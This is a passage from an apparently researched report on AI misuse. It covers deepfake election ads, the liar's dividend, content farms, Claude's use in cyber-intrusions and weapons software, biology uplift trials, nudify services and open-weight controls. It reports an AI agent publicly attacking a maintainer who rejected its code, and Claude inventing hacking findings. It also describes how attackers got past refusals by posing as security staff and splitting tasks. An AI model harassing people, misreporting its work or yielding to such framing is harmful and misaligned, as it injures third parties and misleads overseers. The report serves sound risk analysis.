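James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was one of the main targets in 2026. Rogelberg describes an ad from the opposing campaign in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico won, and Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concludes that such ads did not sway voters in the midterms generally. But Talarico might have won by more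 without the ads. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), notes that an ad can leave viewers with bad feelings about a candidate even when they know it is fake.

FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that the ads may also hurt the side that runs them, because Americans distrust AI. To test this, a campaign would have to show the ads in some randomly chosen areas and not in others, then compare the votes.

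### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Convincing fakes also help people deny things that really happened, a benefit researchers call the "liar's dividend". Nathaniel Persily, a law professor quoted by Axios, considers such denials a bigger danger than voters believing a fake. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris was AI-generated.

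*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a response, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. This response won back more support than an apology or silence did, and it worked across party lines.

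Calling a report fake worked when the report was written but had little effect when participants saw a video. However, the experiments took place before convincing generated video was widely available. A politician's claim that a video is fake is more plausible today, so video may now offer less protection against this tactic.

Participants in the experiments also never heard the lie exposed. In a real scandal, journalists can find witnesses, other recordings or the original file, and a politician who has denied genuine evidence may end up looking worse. The tactic is probably most useful in the last days of a campaign, or against someone who has only one recording and cannot afford to have it examined.

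### Who has to read it all?

A person can now generate a thousand words in seconds, but reading and checking them takes as long as before, so mass-produced text creates extra work for the people who have to review it.

Generated text has spread quickly through content farms, which are websites that publish large amounts of cheap material to earn advertising money. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified 49 AI-generated news sites by May 2023 and 1,271 by May 2025. These counts don't measure readership, and many of the sites probably have few visitors, but they can still harm the people whose names they use. Deck quotes an investigation by the Philadelphia outlet Billy Penn into several local news sites that may be using bots. On one site, at least three journalists had author pages with stories they had not written.

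Fake reviews are harder to count, because a convincing one looks like a real one. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that some customers of Rytr, a writing service, had used it to generate tens of thousands of reviews. The commission did not establish how many of these the customers posted or how many shoppers the reviews misled, and in December 2025 it withdrew its order against the company. If such reviews appear in large numbers, shoppers lose money on poor products and honest sellers lose customers.

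Suchak et al. (2025) examined formulaic scientific papers based on NHANES, a public collection of American health data. These papers typically link one factor, such as a vitamin level, to one disease. The team found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in just over nine months of 2024. Language models make such papers quick to write, and the timing of the increase is consistent with their use, but the team could not show that a model wrote any particular paper. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced articles, may have driven much of the increase.

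Many of these papers tested one link among thousands of possible ones without properly correcting for chance. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a researcher who tests 1,000 links that don't exist will find about 50 that look real. Editors and unpaid reviewers then have to find the errors. If they miss an error, doctors and other researchers may rely on the result.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports to the project were AI-generated junk and only about one in 20 described a real vulnerability. The project received about two reports a week, and three or four people typically spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. Checking them could therefore take 3 to 24 hours of volunteers' time a week.

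The curl volunteers could not ignore the reports, because a real flaw in curl could affect a huge number of devices. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports, hoping to remove the incentive to send junk. Yet curl's developers had also fixed dozens of genuine bugs that outside researchers found with AI tools. Those researchers had checked the tools' output before sending it, instead of leaving that work to the volunteers as the people sending junk did.

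There is much less data on generated harassment. The harassment cases Marchal and colleagues counted include fake pictures as well as text. The comments attacking the Taiwanese game illustrate how an operation can make a few people look like an angry crowd.

AI agents can also attack someone without a person writing the message. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. The person running the agent later said they had not told it to write the post. If that is true, this was carelessness rather than deliberate misuse, but Shambaugh still had to answer the accusations in public.

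## Do language models help people hack systems or make weapons?

Criminals and spies have used language models to do much of the work in real computer break-ins. There is no public record of anyone carrying out a biological or chemical attack with a model's help, so what researchers know about that risk comes mostly from tests and experiments.

Most of the harms described so far take little skill, but breaking into a well-defended network or making a dangerous virus normally takes years of training, which has stopped many people who might otherwise have tried. The risk a model adds therefore depends on how much of the missing expertise it can supply. Researchers use the term "uplift" for what a person can achieve with a model beyond what they could achieve without it.

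### Break-ins with hosted models

The most detailed public accounts come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs programs, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

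The criminal gave Claude a list of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude then looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into them, sorted the stolen files and wrote ransom notes tailored to each victim's finances. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, but Anthropic does not report how much anyone paid.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that relied even more on agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps on their own. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

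People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of which data to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The operators got Claude to take part by posing as employees of security firms and splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

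When hacking, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, so Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the 80 to 90 per cent figure. It measures only how much of the work Claude did, and a few minutes of human judgement may have mattered more than hours of scanning. The report also gives no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. In addition, Anthropic has a commercial interest in its models seeming powerful. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained, after a later Anthropic report, that the company makes claims nobody can verify.

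That later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is easier to check because it lists technical traces for several of its cases, and Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's methods in July. The table shows the four main hacking cases.

| Attackers | What Claude did | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, apparently working for the state | Ran phishing and break-ins, and rebuilt malicious software when security products detected it | Chose targets and refined the automated process | Targeted over 20 organisations; took emails from drone-parts makers and over 300,000 identity records |
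| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Explored networks and copied data | Set general goals and sought payment | Took over a terabyte from one company; in another case, took login tokens for over 40 companies in 34 hours |
| Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | Directed the research and took part in some break-ins | Targeted about 50 organisations and breached several; found over a dozen possible flaws in a month |
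| Lone French-speaking activist | Helped write attack tools and build a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose political targets and used stolen access to Claude | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

### How much skill did the attackers need?

These cases support a narrower claim than Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop repeats that conclusion in its headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The Russian operators seem to have been professionals, and one of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Nobody knows what any of these people could have done without Claude, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were unusual.

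The August 2025 report contains better evidence of models supplying skills that their users lack. Criminals with little technical training used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it to others. North Korean workers who had fraudulently obtained engineering jobs at technology companies seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude's help.

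In the 2026 cases, Claude mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. They mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated systems, although the activist also exploited a previously undocumented flaw. As with phishing, reducing the work involved makes it worthwhile to attack victims who would not have justified the effort before. Giving the model more freedom did not always lead to greater damage, and Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

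A broader sample suggests that writing attack software is the most common use. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 per cent of these accounts used AI to write malware or other offensive tools. Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out for how well they organised the models' work, not for their technical skill. Like other developers' records, the sample covers only the misuse the company caught.

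Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. One Russian-speaking gang attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. These findings are encouraging, but the most careful attackers may have escaped notice.

### Weapons programmes

Claude has also helped people develop conventional weapons. In the most serious case Anthropic describes, a group in northern Yemen used it in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group got others through by hiding what the work was for and spreading it over many sessions. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong. There is no evidence that they put a working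 weapon into use.

The group already had the rocket hardware and knew how to use it, and they used Claude for programming. The same was true of a small Russian team that wrote software for a swarm of armed drones and tested it in simulation.

The public record contains no biological or chemical attack carried out with a language model's help, and no confirmed attempt at one. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats such an attack as a future possibility and predicts how it might happen.

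The closest documented cases involve five working scientists who, according to Anthropic, used Claude or tried to use it for research that could lead to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. One asked for help with a grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic's filter blocked the request, but the reseller that gave these scientists access later began sending blocked requests to other companies' models.

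The amount of help varied widely. A bird flu researcher could use only Anthropic's weaker models and received mostly clerical help with data and planning. In another case, the more capable Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application about a different family of viruses in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the research aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

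Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These cases show that scientists on sensitive projects want to use American models and will evade restrictions to do so, but not whether a model could help someone without scientific training.

### Measuring uplift in a trial

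An uplift trial tests this directly. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, one with access to language models and one with only ordinary internet resources. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so any large difference in their results probably comes from the models. Everyone attempts the same task, in a laboratory or on paper, and judges score the work without knowing who had a model. Researchers often report the result as a ratio:

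uplift = success rate with a model ÷ success rate without one

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate.

The first trials found little evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that an OpenAI study with 100 participants found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, too small to distinguish from chance. The research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model. RAND used models from the summer of 2023, which were far weaker than today's.

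The largest laboratory trial took place between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. Half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

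Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but with so few successes the true value could plausibly lie between 0.24 and 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a tenfold improvement but not a doubling.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with models did better in four of the five tasks, and 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of people without models. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models, though it could not rule out that they had no effect. The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

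Models from the same period helped much more with biology work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

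This study was less rigorous than the laboratory trial in one respect. Ten of the novices switched between working with and without models in a fixed order, and only the other 47 were supposed to be randomly assigned. Still, such a large effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The two studies probably got different results mainly because their tasks differed. A model can answer a question about an experiment almost completely, but it cannot use a pipette or notice that a sample looks wrong.

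*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Amazon in which people with some basic science education planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. One group worked with a model from the start, one worked without it, and one first wrote a plan and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

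The specialists sometimes rated instructions in the model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over ordinary internet use only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. Expert-sounding advice therefore did not reliably produce a better plan, possibly because people with a search engine had found much of the same information.

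### From a test score to an attack

Test scores, uplift results and real attacks provide three grades of evidence. A high test score shows that a model has relevant knowledge. Zhang and colleagues cite a virology test on which a leading model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, but the test did not measure whether a novice would ask the right questions or could follow the answers. In their own study, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using models, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

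An uplift trial tests people as well as the model, but it leaves out much of what a real attacker would face. The volunteers in the laboratory trial had legal access to equipment and did not have to avoid detection, which could make the trial overstate the danger. It could also understate the danger, because they worked fixed hours for eight weeks and a determined attacker might keep trying for years.

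A real attack requires someone to succeed at every step. Suppose there are five steps and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent (0.5⁵). If a model makes one step certain, the total rises only to about 6 per cent, so a high score on a single step may mean little. But if the model raises the chance at every step to 70 per cent, the total rises to about 17 per cent. Modest help at every step can therefore matter more than a lot of help at one. This calculation assumes that success at each step is independent of the others.

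The use of language models has moved from test scores to documented attacks much faster in hacking than in biology, probably because hacking is done entirely on a computer. An agent can try something, see immediately whether it worked and try again, whereas each attempt in a laboratory can take days and needs a person to carry it out.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as telling Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A model may fail a test of dangerous capabilities because the testers prompted it badly, and a trial may find no uplift because it was too small or used the wrong volunteers.

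### What newer models have changed

The large laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year out of date. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have since outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. Better performance on these tasks might prevent some of the errors that held back the volunteers in 2025, but it would not give them hands-on laboratory skill.

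Anthropic's assessments of its models have become less reassuring. It says that tests of its 2025 models, such as Opus 4, clearly showed that they could not meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research. In February 2026 it said it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. By September it could no longer give the earlier assurance about its current models, and it had released Fable 5 with tighter limits on biological questions. This uncertainty does not establish that the models provide such help.

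A small trial from November 2026 shows how hard it is to determine whether language models help people make weapons. Before releasing a language model called Beam, its developers asked 20 novices to plan on paper how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives average scores of 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

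Nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi K3 scored zero, so Kimi K3's average came entirely from two people. The trial had no group without a model, so it cannot show whether those two scored because of Kimi K3, their own ability or luck. For a weapon that could kill many people, the few who succeed matter far more than the typical novice, and very little can be learned about them from a trial with ten people in each group.

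## What makes misuse easier, and what has reduced it?

Making a sexual deepfake takes almost no expertise, whereas building a guided rocket or breaking into a well-defended network still takes some, even with a model's help. The amount of sexual deepfake abuse therefore depends mostly on how easily people can find a tool, pay for it and share the results. Researchers have measured most of these steps, and companies, prosecutors and lawmakers have tried to block several of them.

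### From intention to harm

The table gives one measured fact for each factor that helps people who want to harm someone do so. Most of the facts concern "nudify" services, because researchers have studied them most closely. The main source is the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study of 181 websites where users can turn photographs of real people into sexual images. For *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos had people judge 1,500 pictures from five open image models. In *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments on the anonymous forum 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit.

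| What helps | Measured fact | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model | Open models produced explicit pictures for 47.6% of sexual prompts | Giakoumoglou and colleagues |
| A low price | Some sites charge as little as $1 per picture, often after a few free ones | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| Little need for skill | Forum users who teach others had links to 56.3% of cases in which a newcomer began making images | Medeiros and colleagues |
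| Material about the victim | A nudify site needs one photograph; an adapter can need as few as 20 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue; Medeiros and colleagues |
| Access without identification | Only 2 of 163 sites open to British users verified age | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| A channel to spread the result | Two Telegram channels had about 74,000 members each | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
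| A way to make money | One site says it has paid promoters over $2.6 million | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| Weak detection | NCMEC's staff identified about 14 times as many AI-generated abuse files as companies had flagged | NCMEC |
| Low odds of punishment | 80% of the sites' domain records hid the owner | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |

Other kinds of misuse depend on different factors. A fraudster can easily reach victims by phone, but also needs a bank account that will accept stolen money. Removing any factor helps only if people can't easily replace it.

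### Tools for people who would never run a model

To make a fake nude on their own computer, a person has to download an image model, install software to run it, find a suitable adapter and learn which instructions work. The operator of a nudify site does all this once, so each customer only has to upload a photograph.

Nudification models and commercial apps seem to attract different people. Medeiros and colleagues found 1,049 mentions of one popular nudification model on 4chan but only 18 on Reddit, where users shared links to 54 commercial apps. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) identified 61 active providers on 4chan who fulfilled image requests, encouraged more of them and taught newcomers to make images.

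The 181 websites received about 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. In 2023 the research company Graphika had counted 24 million for 34 services. Some of the difference may come from counting more sites, because the later study included face-swap and general editing tools that lacked safeguards. Adding the sites' figures together also counts a person who tries three sites as three visitors, and nobody knows how many visitors made an image of a real person.

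About 52 per cent of visits to the ten most popular sites were direct, for instance from people who typed in the address. Another 25 per cent came from search engines and 16 per cent from links on other websites. Social media and display advertisements together brought only about 6 per cent, but that was still some 10 million visits in three months. Advertising may also lead to more visits than this share includes, since a person who first sees a site in an advertisement may later return directly.

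Search engines make nudify apps easy to find. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched for them on Google, Bing and Yahoo, all three returned links to the apps on the first page. Six leading chatbots, including Grok, refused to provide a list.

Children can get the same tools through phone apps. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, used four accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy. It searched Apple's and Google's app stores for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps from each search on generated pictures of women who do not exist. It found 135 apps that could undress the women or put them into sexual images or videos. Parental controls did not prevent the downloads, partly because both stores base age ratings on developers' descriptions of their own apps.

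Estimates of the trade's revenue vary widely. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, valued the nudify economy at up to $36 million a year. The Tech Transparency Project reports that the 135 apps it studied have earned $3.9 billion. That figure covers all the apps' earnings to date, including money from people who used them only for ordinary photo editing. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) describes it as the two companies' revenue from nudify apps, which overstates both their share and how much of the money came from nudification.

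### Hosting, sign-in and payment

Nudify sites rely on the same suppliers as ordinary online businesses. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos examined 85 of these sites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. In the later study of 181 sites, Cloudflare served 104. A supplier with millions of customers may not know what each one does, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found no sign that these companies knew what the sites were doing.

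A few suppliers could therefore disrupt much of the trade at once. But the operators can move to another host quickly, and many keep spare sites. A closer look at 28 of the busiest sites found at least 12 groups of domains that seemed to share an operator. One of the most popular services was registered as a company in both England and Belize, while its terms of service specified Estonian law.

Payment companies can also refuse to serve these sites, but operators have found ways around this. Some sites show a familiar card checkout but convert the payment into cryptocurrency. One recruits "dealers" to collect customers' money through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App, and promises them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Others accept Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. Operators probably lose some money and customers by using these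 workarounds, but nobody has published sales figures from before and after a payment company withdrew.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was the best-known website for sexual deepfakes. It opened a week after Reddit banned its original deepfakes forum in 2018, and according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) it grew to more than 650,000 users. It shut down in early May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent.

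Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined whether activity fell or rose on three other forums. They could not simply compare posts before and after, because a forum may grow for unrelated reasons. Instead, they combined other pornography sections of the same forum into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the closure. They then used this average to predict what would have happened without the closure and the new law:

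weekly gap = actual posts − predicted posts

To see whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if it had been the one affected. The last column shows where the section of interest ranked among these sections by how sharply it departed from its prediction.

| Section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
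| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The 4chan gap is about a third of the board's average weekly number of posts. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86 per cent were requests for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

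Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the new law moved the activity elsewhere without reducing it. The study is good evidence that these forums did not shrink, but weaker evidence that the closure made them grow. Image generators were improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased posting in the deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison. Posts on Website A also began to exceed the prediction in March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April.

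The researchers counted posts and did not measure viewing. Many of the 650,000 users may only have watched videos, and some may have stopped when the site disappeared. Despite its fame, MrDeepFakes also received less new material than Website A's deepfake section. Over its lifetime, 1,880 people contributed 48,734 posts to MrDeepFakes, compared with 104,418 posts by 12,151 people in Website A's section.

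After the model hub Civitai banned models of real people, users moved about 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, according to investigations cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025).

### Advertisements, app stores and lawsuits

Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on nudify advertisements, but Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 on its platforms that year. Another Indicator audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found that the company eventually removed 86 per cent of the advertisements it covered, but by then millions of people had seen them. More than 5,900 of these advertisements promoted websites, or came from advertisers, that Indicator had already reported to Meta, so the company could have blocked many of them before they appeared.

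Ten leading nudify sites received over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. During those six months, MrDeepFakes closed, the Take It Down Act was signed and Meta made its promise. Traffic might have grown faster without these events, but they did not drive most visitors away.

App-store removals have had a visible but limited effect. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 nudify apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's, and the companies deleted most of them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found many in March, but the same searches returned none by June. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July.

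By the time of the October test, both stores had blocked searches for "nudify" and "undress", but terms such as "face swap" and "AI kiss" still led to apps that could do the same thing. Apps the stores had removed kept working on the test phones. Apple tightened its rules three days after the Tech Transparency Project contacted it about the findings. Blocking the obvious words probably stops some casual users, but the stores would have to test what apps actually do to find the remaining nudify apps.

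San Francisco had already sued the operators of nudify sites. The city attorney told Indicator that 11 of the sites had shut down, at least in California, and that two defendants had settled (Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). He was still trying to serve one defendant with the lawsuit.

Prosecutors have also seized websites that publish deepfakes. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney took over the domain names of 12 sites that together showed more than 1,200 people. Many were celebrities, but the office also knew of domestic violence cases in which a partner had threatened to release deepfakes. The district attorney declined to say whether anyone would face charges (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*). Seizing a domain name takes away a site's address, but an operator who is free and still has the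 files can republish them at a new address.

The clearest fall in demand followed X's restrictions on Grok in January 2026. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found over 428,000 posts from November to the end of March asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were posted between late December and 11 January, and the number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Some people probably lost interest as the publicity faded, but X also had control that an advertising company or app store lacks, because the same business ran both the model and the site where users shared its pictures.

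### Can people or software spot the fakes?

The experiments described earlier showed that people cannot reliably detect cloned voices, but there is less direct evidence about generated sexual images. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that people rated 31 per cent of the harmful pictures from one model, FLUX.1-dev, as clearly realistic. These ratings do not show how often people would mistake the pictures for photographs.

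Detecting harmful pictures is a separate task from detecting AI-generated ones. In the same study, moderation tools were usually right when they flagged a picture as harmful, but they missed many harmful ones. Detectors of AI-generated images did worse on explicit pictures if their developers had trained them only on harmless ones. More varied training data improved the results.

As with Amazon's scan of its training data, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. If one in 1,000 pictures on a website is AI-generated, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of real photographs, removing every flagged picture would delete about 11 real photographs for every fake.

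Detection can help when the harm depends on someone believing the fake. A bank that recognises a cloned voice can stop a payment, and a newspaper that recognises a fabricated photograph can decline to print it. Detection does much less for the victim of a sexual deepfake. A student's classmates may know the picture is fake and still pass it around, and labelling it as AI-generated does not remove the copies on their phones. A platform that wants to protect her has to know whether she consented, which no detector can tell from the picture, and it has to act just as quickly if the picture is real.

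### Laws on users, platforms and tools

The Take It Down Act avoids the problem of detection by treating real and generated images alike. Since May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove an intimate image and its copies within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Victims can report platforms that don't comply to the Federal Trade Commission, as Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) explains. The law could help considerably on large platforms, given how slowly X responded to reports of non-consensual nudity in the 2024 audit. The forum study does not test the removal duty, because its data end in September 2025.

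The act applies to people who publish images and to platforms that host them, but it does not ban the tools. Britain has gone further, making it a crime since February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, also makes it an offence to supply nudification tools. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) gives 29 June as the date the act would take effect, although governments sometimes bring individual sections into force later.

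Britain's earlier rules on age checks show how much such rules depend on enforcement. Since July 2025, websites with pornographic content have had to verify that British visitors are adults. More than eight months later, only two of the 163 nudify sites open to British users did so. Another 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were over 18. Operators who hide their identities and work abroad have little reason to fear a British regulator unless it can also act through their suppliers.

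The European Union's ban took effect on 2 December 2026, too recently for its effects to be measured. It covers AI systems that produce child abuse material or realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A provider can still sell a general image generator if it has adequate safeguards against such use, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper system for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

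Banning tools is legally harder in the United States, where the Constitution strongly protects speech. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps but argues that the law is probably unconstitutional because it is so broad.

Medeiros and colleagues found that many forum users knew about the laws against sexual deepfakes but were not worried about them. They are probably among the hardest people to deter, because they already have the skills, the files and an anonymous place to post. A teenager who finds an app by chance may give up if it disappears from the app store or if a friend gets into trouble with the police. Researchers have not yet measured how many people stop for these reasons.

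## What changes for a misuser when a model's weights are released?

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its means of stopping misuse. How much this helps a misuser depends on the task, because some tasks need a model far too large for a home computer and others need only one that fits on a laptop.

### One request, two routes

Suppose a fraudster wants a language model to write a program that steals the passwords saved on other people's computers. If they try a hosted model first, they have to give an email address to open an account, and often a phone number or payment card. Some services require more, and Zhang gives Anthropic's identity checks for Claude as an example.

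If a hosted model refuses a fraudster's request, the fraudster can reword it, perhaps claiming to work in security, as the spies who used Claude did. Even if this works, a separate filter may block the request or the answer. The service can also keep records, which help staff notice a pattern and close the account. The fraudster can open another account, but the developer may have updated its filters by then, so the earlier wording may no longer work.

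The fraudster then downloads an open-weight model from a model hub and runs it on their own computer. The model may refuse the same request, but the fraudster can keep rewording it without anyone noticing, or look for a copy that someone else has altered to refuse less.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | An account, sometimes with a payment card or proof of identity | Often none, though some files require users to accept conditions |
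| Refusals | Trained into the model, though users sometimes get round them | Trained into the model, but users can remove them |
| Filters | The developer can check requests and answers | None, unless the user installs them |
| Logging | The developer can keep and search records | The developer receives no records |
| Bans | The developer can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Updates | Reach all users of the service | Reach only people who choose to install them |

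Logging matters most when a misuser needs many attempts. If the developer had a 2 per cent chance of catching the fraudster in each session, the fraudster would have only about a 13 per cent chance of completing 100 sessions uncaught (0.98¹⁰⁰). With released weights running on their own computer, they could run 100 sessions, or 10,000, with no risk of being caught through the developer's logs.

Downloading a model avoids only the controls on the model itself. A fraudster who uses it to write malware still has to get the program past antivirus software and take the victims' money without a bank blocking the payment.

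### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: broader access, greater customisability, local use, no way to withdraw the model, and no monitoring.

Releasing the weights broadens access because a developer can't easily enforce limits on who gets them. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted more than 3 billion downloads by people and software across about 1,500 open language models between November 2023 and March 2026. The number of users is certainly much smaller, since one company may download the same file many times.

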